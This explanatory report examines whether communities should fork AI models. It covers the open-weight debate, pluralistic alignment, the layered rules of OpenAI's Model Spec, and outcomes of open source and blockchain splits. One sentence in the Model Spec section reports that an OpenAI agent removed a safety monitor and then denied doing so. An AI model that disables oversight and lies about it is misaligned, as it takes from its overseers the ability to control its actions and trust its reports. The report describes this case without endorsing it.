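Commercial interests affect both sides. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the push for the open letter began when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models. Anthropic's critics said it wanted to protect its closed models from such competition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) adds that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, and that it was approaching a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Other companies have an interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, Hugging Face hosts open models, and Meta and Mistral have built businesses partly around releasing them. But Google and OpenAI signed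 even though they also depend on closed models. A company's business model is therefore a reason to check its arguments, but it doesn't reliably predict which side the company will take.

### Why defenders of open models object

The signatories mainly reply that restriction concentrates power. If only a few companies hold advanced models, a breach or a hidden fault at one of them affects everybody, and outsiders may be unable to detect it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change makes the political version of this argument. She thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

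The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities. Supporters of restriction could answer that unsophisticated attackers gain the most from a model's help, so a rule that stopped only them could still be worth having.

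The two sides also disagree about who benefits when everyone has a capable model. The letter's signatories say defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many teams looking for flaws will find more of them. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while even the fastest vaccine programme takes years. Both could be right about different fields, because a company that finds a software flaw first can repair it much faster than anyone can protect people against a new virus.

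Hedlin notes that most capable open-weight models now come from China, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so an American rule about publication wouldn't reach them. Hedlin proposes that the United States either make safer open-weight models a national priority or leave their development to China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, because it has as much to fear from them as anyone.

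### One model with many values

Much of what communities want from a fork may not require one. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a single model can be pluralistic on a question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. Asked about eating meat, the model might explain the argument from animal suffering, the rules of several religions and the view that eating animals is natural. If the developer counts too many answers as reasonable, the model will give weak claims the same standing as strong ones.

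Steerable pluralism means that the model answers from a particular perspective on request and reflects it faithfully. The perspective could be that of a culture, a philosophy or a single value. For example, someone could ask for a Jain's answer to a question about eating meat, and then for a utilitarian's.

A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of opinion in some population *G*. It gives each answer *y* as often as members of *G* would:

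P(*y* | *x*, model) = P(*y* | *x*, *G*)

If 80 per cent of a country's people think eating meat is acceptable, the model gives that answer in about 80 of 100 separate conversations and the opposite answer in the other 20. This is useful for simulating an opinion survey, but less useful to someone who asks for advice once and gets one view at random. A harmful opinion will also come up often if many people hold it.

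The first two kinds need no fork, because one model can describe several views in a reply or switch between them when asked. *Modular Pluralism*, an earlier design, combined a general model with separate community models and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training a single small model to give the range of views directly. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers think ordinary alignment training is already compatible with presenting a range of views, since longer conversational answers tend to include several perspectives. The review also treats cultural adaptation and personalisation as forms of steering.

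Matching a population's opinions is more likely to need a separate version of the model. Sorensen and colleagues' early experiments suggested that standard alignment training makes models worse at this. They discuss remedies such as training a model on more of the population's writing or on its survey answers. A model can't match both Sweden's and Nigeria's opinions by default, though a good enough one might imitate either on request.

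Steering has limits too. A model can't adopt a perspective in a language it barely knows, and no instruction would have given the original Llama the Basque that Sainz and colleagues taught it. Steering a model that someone else runs also doesn't provide the privacy for which the hospital in Aarau wanted its own copy. The effects of steering can be superficial. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of making decisions were about equally accurate in their final answers, so the answers alone didn't show whose values had been applied. And the company that runs a steerable model can change or withdraw it. Language, privacy and independence are therefore better reasons to fork than a wish for a different point of view, which a community can often get by instructing an existing model.

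### Adjustable behaviour inside firm boundaries

None of the three kinds of pluralism requires a model to do whatever a community wants. Sorensen and colleagues expect people to customise a model "within the bounds" of its guardrails. They allow safety rules to narrow the range of reasonable answers, and suggest a developer may refuse to let anyone steer a model towards hate speech.

OpenAI turns this idea into working rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the October 2026 revision. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

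The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec differ in how easily people can change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that root-level instructions come only from the Spec itself, so neither developers nor users can override them. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, while the context of a conversation can be enough to override guidelines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, writes that most of the rules are adjustable, with firm limits only where people need protection. For example, the model should approach questions objectively, but it can take a side if asked. A campaign group could therefore have it argue for one party without changing any weights.

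The firm limits can still change. Mowshowitz compared the new version of the Spec with the old one and found that the red-line principles, OpenAI's highest commitments on human safety and human rights, were unchanged. But OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from the root level to the user level. It had also added a root-level instruction to treat those side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. Writing a limit down also doesn't guarantee that a model will respect it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

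Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore every level of such a hierarchy. Fixed limits on forks therefore need safeguards that survive retraining, licences and hosting rules that people obey, or both.

### Who chooses the limits

Pluralists object that somebody has to decide what is fixed, which gives back to a few organisations much of the power that forking was supposed to take from them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that defining reasonable answers and choosing which perspectives to allow could both be arbitrary. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want control of AI to rest with a few. It now asks the public where they disagree with the Spec, but it still makes the final decision, as Anthropic did after its experiment with a public constitution.

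Governments could choose the limits instead, but some could use them to protect censorship. DeepSeek-R1 refuses to discuss Tiananmen, for example, and a censor would want no variant to change that. Even a neutral-sounding rule can have this effect. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec's account of root-level rules puts more emphasis on violations of applicable laws, a change he dislikes. A limit defined by local law would cover political speech in a country that punishes criticism of its rulers.

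The externality argument offers a better way to choose, by listing a behaviour only if it could seriously harm people outside the community, whatever the community itself thinks of it. The list would then cover weapons and trafficking, which Rager and colleagues found models from different developers already refuse to help with, and leave religion, tone and most politics open to change. Countries would also be more likely to agree on a short list like this than on a full code of conduct.

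Fixed limits don't settle every case. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders, and Mishcon de Reya counts authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. A fixed limit on writing exploits would obstruct those testers unless somebody vetted them, and the vetters would have considerable power over the field. A government might also insist that dissent endangers the public. Fixed limits are easier to defend when they are few and specific, but making them more specific increases the number of harmful requests that fall just outside them.

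### Where the positions disagree about facts

These disagreements are partly about values, but each position also depends on factual claims that the history of forks can help to test.

- **What forks usually become.** Advocates of free forking expect communities to maintain versions that serve people whom the upstream neglects. Supporters of restriction expect unrestricted copies that anyone can use. Counting forks won't settle this by itself, because one very dangerous copy could outweigh a thousand useful ones, and a thousand weak or redundant copies might add almost no harm.
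- **Whether values and safeguards can be separated.** The fixed-limits position depends on this more than the others do. If teaching a model a new language or political outlook regularly weakens its refusals, communities will breach the limits without meaning to. If developers can make safeguards survive retraining, much of the case for withholding weights disappears. Amodei mentions promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules.
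- **Whether rules on forks work.** Both restriction and fixed limits need people to follow rules after they have a copy, or need someone to stop them from getting one. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could even implement a ban on open weights. Rules that bind only honest users would burden hospitals and language groups while leaving attackers alone, though rules that merely make unrestricted models harder to find could still reduce casual misuse.
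- **Whether older forks are a fair guide.** Nvidia and its co-signatories begin their letter with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and argue that transparency made software more secure. But a programmer can read code and repair a fault in it, whereas nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way. When a software fork fails, the people it lets down are also mostly its own users. If a single model fork could do great harm to outsiders, a long record of harmless software forks would be only weak evidence that forking models is safe.

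## What happened to open source projects that forked

Programmers have forked open source projects since at least the early 1990s, leaving a long record of how forks turn out. Well-known projects have often survived alongside their forks. Among ordinary projects on GitHub, development usually stops on either the original or the fork, and most forks never exchange code with the original. Developers have mostly forked to change what a program does or who runs it, and rarely over moral or cultural values.

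### The best-known forks

Robles and González-Barahona tried to list every significant fork, and counted a fork as significant if the English Wikipedia mentioned it. In August 2011 they went through about 1,500 Wikipedia pages, which gave them 220 forks. They then looked for the date, reason and outcome of each one, mostly on the projects' own websites. This is how they classified the reasons:

| Main reason for forking | Forks | Share | Example |
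|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, usually a feature the original lacked | 60 | 27.3% | Poppler, from the PDF viewer xpdf |
| The original had stopped or seemed likely to | 44 | 20.0% | The Apache web server, from NCSA HTTPd |
| More community control | 29 | 13.2% | LibreOffice, from OpenOffice |
| Legal issues | 24 | 10.9% | X.Org, from XFree86 |
| A company's commercial strategy | 20 | 9.1% | Apple's WebKit, from KHTML |
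| Differences among the developers | 16 | 7.3% | OpenBSD, from NetBSD |
| Experiment | 5 | 2.3% | |
| Not found | 22 | 10.0% | |

The legal issues include licence changes, which *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) covers as a cause of forks. Many forks had two or three of these reasons, and the researchers had to choose one. For example, somebody forked the chat program Pidgin because its developers refused to let users resize the box they typed in. The study lists this as a technical fork, although the dispute was about more than the text box.

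The original and the fork both survived in 95 cases (43.6 per cent). Only the original died in 65 cases (29.8 per cent), and only the fork died in 30 (13.8 per cent). Both died in 19 cases (8.7 per cent), and seven forks (3.2 per cent) merged back into the original. Zhou and colleagues mistakenly swap the figures for dead forks and dead originals when they summarise these results.

David Wheeler, who writes about open source, had expected most forks to die, because announcing a fork is easy but maintaining it takes a lot of work. Of the 65 originals that died, 44 had been forked because they were already dead or in danger, which is why the overall results seem to contradict him. Without those cases, 21 originals and 30 forks died, so a fork that competed with a healthy project was somewhat more likely to fail than its rival. All 44 rescue forks outlived their originals. People must have tried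 and failed to revive other projects, but Wikipedia is unlikely to include failed rescues.

### Hard forks on GitHub

Zhou and colleagues wanted to include the forks that nobody writes about. On GitHub, a hard fork looks just like a copy that somebody made to prepare a contribution, so they wrote a program to tell them apart. It began by collecting forks with at least one of these signs of independence:

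- a description that includes the phrase "fork of";
- at least three proposed changes from people other than the owner;
- at least 100 changes of its own;
- more than a year of development;
- a new name.

This produced 63,314 candidates. The program discarded any with fewer than three stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. It also discarded forks that had sent 30 per cent or more of their changes to the upstream, or whose owners had done much of the upstream's work. That left 15,306 hard forks among GitHub's 47 million forks, or about one in 3,000. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and thought 14 were not hard forks. They knew of only three hard forks suitable for testing whether the program missed any. It found all three, but three were too few to estimate how many it had missed overall.

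The outcomes were very different from those of the famous forks:

| Outcome | Famous forks (Robles and González-Barahona) | GitHub hard forks (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects stay active | 95 (43.6%) | 779 (5.1%) |
| The fork outlasts the original | 65 (29.8%) | 7,856 (51.3%) |
| The original outlasts the fork | 30 (13.8%) | 6,251 (40.8%) |
| Neither survives | 19 (8.7%) | 420 (2.7%) |
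| The fork merges back | 7 (3.2%) | no separate count |

The two columns don't match perfectly. On GitHub, a project that outlasted the other may also have stopped later. The 420 cases in which neither survived are attempts to revive a dead project, and each attempt lasted six months at most. Another 632 attempts lasted longer, so by this low standard about 60 per cent of GitHub rescues succeeded, compared with all of the famous ones.

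Zhou and colleagues give a higher figure for cases where both projects stay active. They put this at 1,157 forks, or 8.8 per cent, in the text, but the table rows they cite add up to 1,355, which fits the percentage better. Those rows include 576 forks of dead projects that were never revived. Without them, the total is 779.

The figures of 43.6 and 5.1 per cent differ mainly because the researchers found forks in different ways. A fork usually has to achieve something before anyone mentions it in Wikipedia, whereas a project on GitHub can easily get three stars from its developer's friends. The two studies also define forks differently. Robles and González-Barahona require a new name, but only about 36 per cent of the hard forks on GitHub had one. Many of the GitHub forks were not intended to be independent projects at first. More than half of the 18 maintainers whom Zhou and colleagues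 interviewed had copied a project to contribute to it, and began developing their copy separately after the original developers ignored or rejected their changes.

Small software projects often stop even when nobody forks them, and neither study compared forked projects with similar unforked ones, so the studies don't show that forking usually causes one of the projects to stop. The GitHub figures are the better guide to what happens to a typical fork, while the Wikipedia sample is more useful for judging what a fork can achieve if it attracts enough people.

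### How rarely fixes travel

When a fork and the original project share most of their code, a fault in one is often in the other too. Developers can copy a repair between them, but they seldom do. Of the 15,306 hard forks, 14,254 came from projects that were active at the time. Zhou and colleagues' table shows no exchange of code in 11,777 of these, about 83 per cent. About 13 per cent of the forks ever took a change from the original project, and about 6 per cent sent one back. Even when both projects stayed active, 78 per cent of the pairs exchanged nothing.

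These figures miss some exchanges, such as fixes that developers copied by hand. The program had also discarded the forks that contributed most to their upstreams. But *Reuse and Maintenance Practices among Divergent Forks* (2022), which covers Android, JavaScript and .NET software, found a similar pattern. *Variant Forks* (Businge, Zerouali and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same lead author, reports that only about 11 per cent of the earlier study's 10,979 pairs had exchanged code.

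The maintainers Zhou and colleagues interviewed often wanted to cooperate. Several hoped to merge with the upstream one day but had no plans to, and others were interested in the upstream's changes but didn't follow them. Moving a change between two versions gets harder as they diverge, and few people have time to read everything another project does.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects. Upstream maintainers accepted 90 per cent of the contributions they received from forks, but the median fork offered only about 7 per cent of its changes. Maintainers seldom rejected contributions for technical reasons. In about a quarter of the rejections sampled, someone else had already contributed the same thing, which is the kind of duplicated work that critics of forking complain about.

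Most of the unshared work was probably useless to other projects. The researchers screened half a million changes that existed only in forks for any that another project in the same family could use. They found 12,284 matches between a change and a project, so the screening identified at most about 2.5 per cent of the changes as worth passing on. It was deliberately strict and may have missed some, and even one missing change matters if it repairs a security flaw. In 83 of the 153 security-related matches that the researchers examined by hand, the other project appeared to have a known, unrepaired vulnerability.

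Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, looked for the same problem in public code more generally. They traced known vulnerabilities into 2.2 million forks and found that 1.7 million of these seemed to lack at least one repair in their latest version. Most were probably copies that hardly anyone uses, so the researchers concentrated on severe vulnerabilities in popular forks and read the code in 195 cases. The repair was missing in 135. In the other 60, the fork's developers had fixed the flaw in some other way, so a lack of visible exchange doesn't prove that a fork is unsafe. (A single fork accounted for 100 of the 195 cases, and the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could really use the flaws.)

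They also told the maintainers about the problem. Sony's developers, who maintain a version of Linux for Xperia phones, fixed it within days. But most of those who replied admitted the problem and said they lacked the people to keep up with upstream changes.

Users may not know that they depend on such a fork. Zhu and colleagues describe a serious flaw in a family of libraries that unpack archive files. The maintainers of the most widely used fork, tokio-tar, had effectively abandoned it without announcing this, and many programs still relied on it. Another fork had fixed the flaw, but developers had to notice the problem and switch to get the fix.

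A fork's maintainers have to do much of the upkeep themselves. If they stop, their users can lose protections that the upstream project's users still receive, even though nobody meant to remove them.

### What the people who fork say they want

Businge and colleagues surveyed people who maintained a fork while the original was also still active. They wrote to 762 maintainers and got 105 replies, each about a different fork. Many gave more than one motive, and of the 145 motives in total, 84 were technical, 34 concerned governance, three were legal and 24 were something else, such as supporting a project of their own.

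The technical motives ranged from small conveniences to new purposes. One maintainer forked a program because "I wanted to add some aesthetics". Another turned a list of websites that offer two-factor authentication into a list of websites that accept the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Cash.

Complaints about governance often began with a technical request. Eighteen people said the original project's developers had responded slowly or not at all, and 15 said they were unwilling to accept a feature. Only four people gave governance as their sole motive. One maintainer had submitted a large set of changes in February 2018. It attracted 218 comments and was still undecided in October 2021.

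About three quarters of the respondents said an individual decided to fork, and a quarter said a community did. In 72 per cent of cases, none of the original project's developers worked on the fork in its first six months. Just over half said the two projects had never discussed their direction with each other. Software forks more often start with one person who needs something and gets tired of waiting, although others may join later. People who argue for letting communities fork AI models usually assume that a group decides together what it wants.

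The survey covers only forks that survived, and only maintainers who chose to reply. Nyman and Mikkonen (2011) avoided both problems in *To Fork or Not to Fork* by reading project descriptions on SourceForge, a popular code-sharing site before GitHub. They found 566 projects whose developers described them as forks, and 381 of the descriptions gave a reason. In 72 per cent of these, the developers wanted to change the program's content or make technical changes, such as getting it to run on a different operating system.

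Nyman and Mikkonen had expected many forks to come from quarrels, but found only four whose descriptions mentioned a disagreement or a breach of trust. The true number is probably higher, because the descriptions were short, developers may not want to advertise a quarrel, and at least one project mentioned a dispute elsewhere but not on SourceForge. Still, most people who forked seem to have had no grievance. Many credited the original developers, and some hoped the original project would eventually adopt their changes.

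Perhaps 6 per cent of forks adapted a program to a language or country. One displayed Hebrew from right to left, another met German accounting requirements, and a third handled New Zealand elections. These are the closest software equivalents to the Basque and Wolof language models.

### Node.js and io.js

Node.js runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, on servers. The cloud company Joyent bought its copyright and trademark in 2010. By 2014, many of the main contributors wanted to run the project themselves through a neutral foundation. According to *Io.js* (2014), an account by someone involved, six of the project's top eight contributors sat on the group's technical committee.

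A group of Node.js contributors first worked on a copy that was still called "node", but Joyent's chief executive told them the name violated the company's trademark. So in November 2014, one of the contributors, Fedor Indutny, started a fork called io.js. Its goals included weekly releases and ownership by contributors "outside of corporate control". The group expected to rejoin Node.js if Joyent's new advisory board kept moving towards the same goals.

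The io.js fork rejoined Node.js in less than a year. Dolan reported in *Node.js and io.js leaders are building an open, neutral Node.js Foundation* (May 2015) that the io.js committee had voted to join the new foundation. The organisers had used io.js's rules to draft the foundation's. That September, the Node.js Foundation (2015) released a version that combined the two projects. Joyent became one of the foundation's leading corporate members.

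The fork disappeared because its makers got what they wanted, which illustrates Hirschman's point that people have more influence over an organisation if they can leave it. But they had written much of the software, and Joyent would have struggled to replace them. Speakers of a small language who fork a company's AI model would have much less power over the company, because it can keep developing the model without them.

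### OpenOffice and LibreOffice

OpenOffice, a free office suite, belonged to Sun Microsystems until Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Developers who worried about Oracle's plans started LibreOffice later that year. According to *A brief history of LibreOffice*, by one of the people involved, they invited Oracle to join their foundation and donate the OpenOffice name, 80 new developers joined in the first two weeks, and most of the groups working on versions in other languages switched to LibreOffice.

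Oracle instead gave OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open source projects. By then OpenOffice was losing its developers. *Long-Term Sustainability of Open Source Software Communities beyond a Fork* (Gamalielsson and Lundell, 2012) found no sign of stagnation at LibreOffice 15 months after the split. Linux Pro Magazine's *End of OpenOffice?* reports that most OpenOffice developers eventually moved to LibreOffice, and a member of the OpenOffice project warned that it might have to be retired. In 2022, LibreOffice's developers made 11,698 changes to their code and OpenOffice's made 199, according to a comparison that LibreOffice publishes. LibreOffice isn't a neutral source, but bias alone is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly sixty to one.

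OpenOffice is still active and released a security update in November 2025 (Apache OpenOffice, 2025). However, heise online's *Because of security vulnerabilities* reports that Apache's security team had confirmed flaws that had gone unrepaired since at least November 2023. In this case, users who stayed with the original had weaker protection than those who switched to the fork.

LibreOffice's success didn't settle who should control it. In *The Schisms of Open/Libre/Only Office*, the open source lawyer Meeker describes a new split in its community and concludes that neither companies nor non-profits have a solution to such disputes.

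### The BSD systems

BSD began as a version of the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley's final open source release lacked six files because they contained code belonging to the telephone company AT&T. *The Evolution of FreeBSD Governance* (McKusick and Rice, 2017) recounts how Bill Jolitz wrote replacements and released a complete system for ordinary PCs, called 386BSD. Other developers found his progress too slow and forked 386BSD to create FreeBSD. A separate group created NetBSD from the same system. Theo de Raadt later started OpenBSD after falling out with NetBSD's other core developers.

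Impatience and a personal quarrel caused two of the splits among the BSD operating systems, but the systems later specialised. Voss, who writes a technology blog, describes FreeBSD as the generalist, OpenBSD as putting security first, and NetBSD as running on the widest range of machines. DragonFly, a later system, has its own file system. The reason for a fork can therefore be a poor guide to what it eventually contributes.

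The differences make it harder to write software that runs on every BSD system. *Porting Kernel Code to Four BSDs and Linux* (Metz, 1999) describes work on networking software that had to run on FreeBSD, NetBSD, OpenBSD and the commercial BSD/OS, and reports that the systems were growing further apart. But BSD developers have kept sharing their work. *Visual Exploration Support for Cross-Project Porting* (Gotimukul, 2014) describes extensive copying of changes and repairs between the three free systems, although tracking where each change came from takes a lot of time. Of the three cases, BSD comes closest to useful pluralism, because the systems serve different needs and their developers still share repairs.

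### Function, control or values

Among the famous forks, function and control were about equally common reasons. Technical and experimental forks make up 65 of the 220, or 30 per cent. Another 65 were over community control, commercial strategy or differences among developers, though some of those differences may not have been about control. In the broader samples from SourceForge and GitHub, function is clearly the more common reason. This may be because people only fight for control of projects they think are worth controlling, and most small projects aren't.

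Values do play a part in forks. The people behind io.js thought contributors should own the project they worked on. Some developers on SourceForge forked a program to keep an open version in case the original became closed. OpenBSD's priority on security is also a judgement about what matters most in an operating system. But these values are about how people should make software, and none of the studies has a category for religious, moral or political differences among users. Even forks for particular countries mostly changed practical things, such as accounting rules.

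The history of open source forks supports part of the case for letting communities fork AI models, because it shows that forks can serve people whom the original neglects and take control away from a company. It offers much less evidence about whether people with different moral views would build and maintain their own versions. They may never have had a reason to try, because software like a web server takes no position on moral questions such as marriage, which people ask chatbots about directly.

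## What happened to blockchains that split

Blockchain communities have split over questions that software projects rarely face, such as whether to take back stolen money. In the best-known splits, one chain ended up with nearly all the value and the other with a small following. People who copied Bitcoin's code have also been slow to repair flaws that Bitcoin had already fixed. But a split can give a dissatisfied group what it wants, as in 2020, when many users left the social network Steemit after a takeover.

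### Copying a ledger

A software fork copies only code, but a chain split also copies the ledger, including its whole history and everyone's balance. Axios (2022) explains that when Bitcoin split in 2017, everyone who had bitcoin then had Bitcoin Cash as well. Axios also describes forking as a check on the developers who maintain a blockchain's code, which is consistent with Hirschman's argument about exit.

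The copied coins are worth something only if other people accept them. Users, exchanges and miners have to decide which chain's coin to take. Bitcoin uses miners, as Ethereum did until some years after its split. Miners are computers that compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and earns new coins. If there are two valid versions of the ledger, the network follows the one with the most work behind it, usually the longer one. A split therefore divides the computing power that protects the ledger.

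Kohn Faran and Granot (2025), in *Philosophical Foundations of Cryptocurrency Splits*, argue that this makes splitting very costly. They cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. If a network with *n* users split evenly, the two halves would together be worth 2 × (*n*/2)², or half as much as the original network. They conclude that people split a blockchain only when they cannot settle a fundamental dispute.

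A split copies the tokens on a ledger but not the outside assets that some of them represent, so one house can end up with two tokens. Schär (2020) warns about this problem in *Blockchain Forks* and advises firms that hold coins for clients to decide in advance which new chains they will support.

### When a split lasts

Schär also works out which rule changes divide a blockchain. He treats each version of the rules as the set of blocks it allows. For example, halving the maximum block size makes the rules stricter, and doubling it makes them looser.

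| Change to the rules | Most mining power adopts it | Most mining power keeps the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | One chain | Lasting split likely |
| Looser | Lasting split likely | One chain |
| Each version allows blocks that the other rejects | Lasting split | Lasting split |

Suppose the new rules allow bigger blocks. If most miners keep the old rules, the chain of small blocks grows faster. Computers running the new rules accept small blocks too, so they abandon their own chain for that one. But if most miners adopt the new rules, computers running the old rules reject the first big block and everything built on it. They continue on a separate chain for as long as somebody mines it.

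For looser rules, Schär gives the chance that the next block splits the chain as:

P(split) = (*r*new / *R*) × (1 − |*S*old| / |*S*new|)

Here *r*new / *R* is the share of mining power that follows the new rules, and *S*old and *S*new are the sets of blocks that each version allows. If 60 per cent of the mining power follows the new rules, and half the blocks allowed by the new rules would break the old ones, the chance that a given block breaks the old rules is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. The chance that at least one of ten blocks does so is about 97 per cent. The formula treats every permitted block as equally likely, but miners choose what to put in a block. Schär did not test the formula on actual splits.

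### The theft that divided Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain that can store and run programs, called smart contracts, as well as record payments in its coin, ether. In April 2016, a group of these contracts went live as the DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund without managers. People sent it ether and received votes on which projects to fund. It raised about $150 million, or 14 per cent of all ether, according to Hu and Miller (2023), in *Are Cryptocurrency Forks Wealth Creating?*

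The DAO's contract had a bug. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June, somebody began using a program that requested another withdrawal before the balance changed, and took about $50 million. Ethereum itself had worked correctly, and every withdrawal was valid under its rules.

Some community members proposed changing Ethereum's software to undo the withdrawals. Supporters argued that the withdrawals were theft, even if the code allowed them. They said most investors weren't programmers and had reasonably expected their money to be safe, so the investors' failure to spot a technical flaw didn't entitle anyone to take it. They also feared that a theft from Ethereum's most prominent project would destroy confidence in the whole system.

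Opponents replied that "code is law". They argued that investors had agreed to the contract as written and bore the risk of any mistake in it. They also argued that a ledger was useful because nobody could alter it, and that an exception for a sympathetic case would end that. Some also saw the plan as a favour to people close to the Ethereum Foundation, the organisation behind the project, and many of Ethereum's developers did stand to lose money in the DAO.

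The change took effect on 20 July 2016. Most of the community adopted it, including Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, and their chain kept the name Ethereum. A minority continued with the unaltered ledger, which became Ethereum Classic. Neither side's computers could accept the other's record of who owned the ether, so this split seems to belong in the last row of the table.

The split between Ethereum and Ethereum Classic is the clearest example of a fork over values, because the chains began with nearly the same software and differed over a single moral decision. Money also mattered, since the DAO's investors could recover their ether only on the altered chain. Kohn Faran and Granot don't try to measure how much principle mattered relative to profit. They also point out that both sides believed in property rights but disagreed about whether the contract's code or a broader sense of fairness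 should define those rights.

### The first months of two Ethereums

Kiffer, Levin and Mislove (2017), in *Stick a fork in it*, ran nodes, the computers that make up a blockchain network, on both Ethereum and Ethereum Classic and compared nine months of records. They estimate that Ethereum Classic lost roughly 90 per cent of its nodes as soon as the chains separated. They inferred this from how few blocks the network produced, so the figure is an estimate of lost mining power rather than lost nodes.

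The loss nearly stopped the smaller chain. Ethereum adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that miners find a block about every 14 seconds, but it can adjust only a little with each block. After most of the miners left, Ethereum Classic's puzzle was still set for a much larger network, so the chain produced almost no blocks for nearly a day, and the average wait rose above 1,200 seconds. Losing 90 per cent of its mining power would have raised the wait only to about 140 seconds, so at the worst point the chain may have had closer to 1 per cent of its former power.

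Ethereum Classic took two days to return to its normal rate of producing blocks. Over the next two weeks, Ethereum's mining difficulty fell while Ethereum Classic's rose by a similar amount, which suggests that some miners moved back to Ethereum Classic. Kiffer and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because the ledger doesn't identify individual miners.

After that, miners seem to have cared more about profit than principle. They had to do almost exactly the same amount of computing to earn a dollar on either chain, as you would expect if they moved to whichever paid better. Ethereum ended up with about ten times the mining power of Ethereum Classic but, for most of the period, only two and a half times as many transactions.

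The split also let people collect a payment twice. Someone with 10 ether before the split had 10 on each chain afterwards. If they then paid 10 ether to a shop on Ethereum, the shop could copy the signed payment to Ethereum Classic and receive 10 coins there too, because both chains used the same format. Users could prevent this by moving their coins to a new address on each chain, but many didn't.

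Few people had expected Ethereum Classic to survive, so neither chain's developers dealt with payments being copied from one chain to the other until it happened. They later let users mark a payment as valid on one chain only. Copied payments peaked just after the split, but there were still hundreds a day in spring 2017. Some were probably made deliberately by users who wanted the same payment to go through on both chains.

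### Attacks on Ethereum Classic

A miner with more computing power than the rest of a network combined can rewrite the recent history of its ledger. The attacker sends coins to an exchange, trades them for something else and withdraws it. Meanwhile, they secretly build a longer version of the ledger that leaves out the transfer. When they publish it, the network adopts it because it is longer, and the attacker has the coins back. This is a 51 per cent attack, and spending the same coins twice is a double-spend.

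Ethereum Classic's supporters had refused on principle to rewrite their ledger, but attackers rewrote it at least four times:

- On 5 January 2019, they double-spent 219,500 coins worth $1.1 million, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability* (2019).
- Between 31 July and 1 August 2020, a miner double-spent 807,260 coins worth $5.6 million. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*, an analysis by a blockchain data company, estimates that the miner rented the necessary computing power for about $192,000.
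- On 5 and 6 August 2020, the same miner replaced 4,236 blocks and double-spent about $1.68 million, as Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* reports.
- On 29 August 2020, another attack replaced more than 7,000 blocks, or about two days of mining, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

The attack that began on 31 July brought in about 29 times what the computing power cost. Bitquery (2020) warns that the same thing can happen to any blockchain of this type if mining power is cheap to rent. A small chain that splits from a large one is especially vulnerable if both use the same puzzle, because many more suitable machines exist than the small chain needs. So the people who kept Ethereum's original principle got a ledger that outsiders could alter more easily.

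### Bitcoin Cash and its descendants

Bitcoin split over the size of its blocks, which looked like a purely technical question. By 2017, people were making more payments than the blocks could hold, so fees rose and payments took a long time to go through. One camp wanted to raise the block size limit from 1 to 8 megabytes. The other wanted to keep the limit and handle small payments on separate networks built on top of Bitcoin, because it feared that bigger blocks would need more powerful computers and that eventually only large organisations could afford to keep a full copy of the ledger.

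Kohn Faran and Granot see the Bitcoin dispute as a disagreement about freedom. One side wanted to prevent any powerful group from controlling Bitcoin, and the other wanted demand to set the size of blocks rather than a limit imposed by developers. The two sides negotiated a compromise in New York, with a 2-megabyte limit, but it failed to win wide support. Supporters of bigger blocks started Bitcoin Cash on 1 August 2017.

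According to Schär's analysis, a looser limit that only a minority of miners adopted shouldn't have caused a lasting split. Bitcoin Cash probably survived because the two chains also recorded payments in incompatible ways. Kiffer and colleagues note that developers on both sides expected both chains to last and wanted to stop people from copying payments from one to the other.

The split caused lasting resentment. Fortune (2018) reported from Tokyo that much of a once close community had become estranged, and that the arguments had moved from technology to ethics, censorship and party politics.

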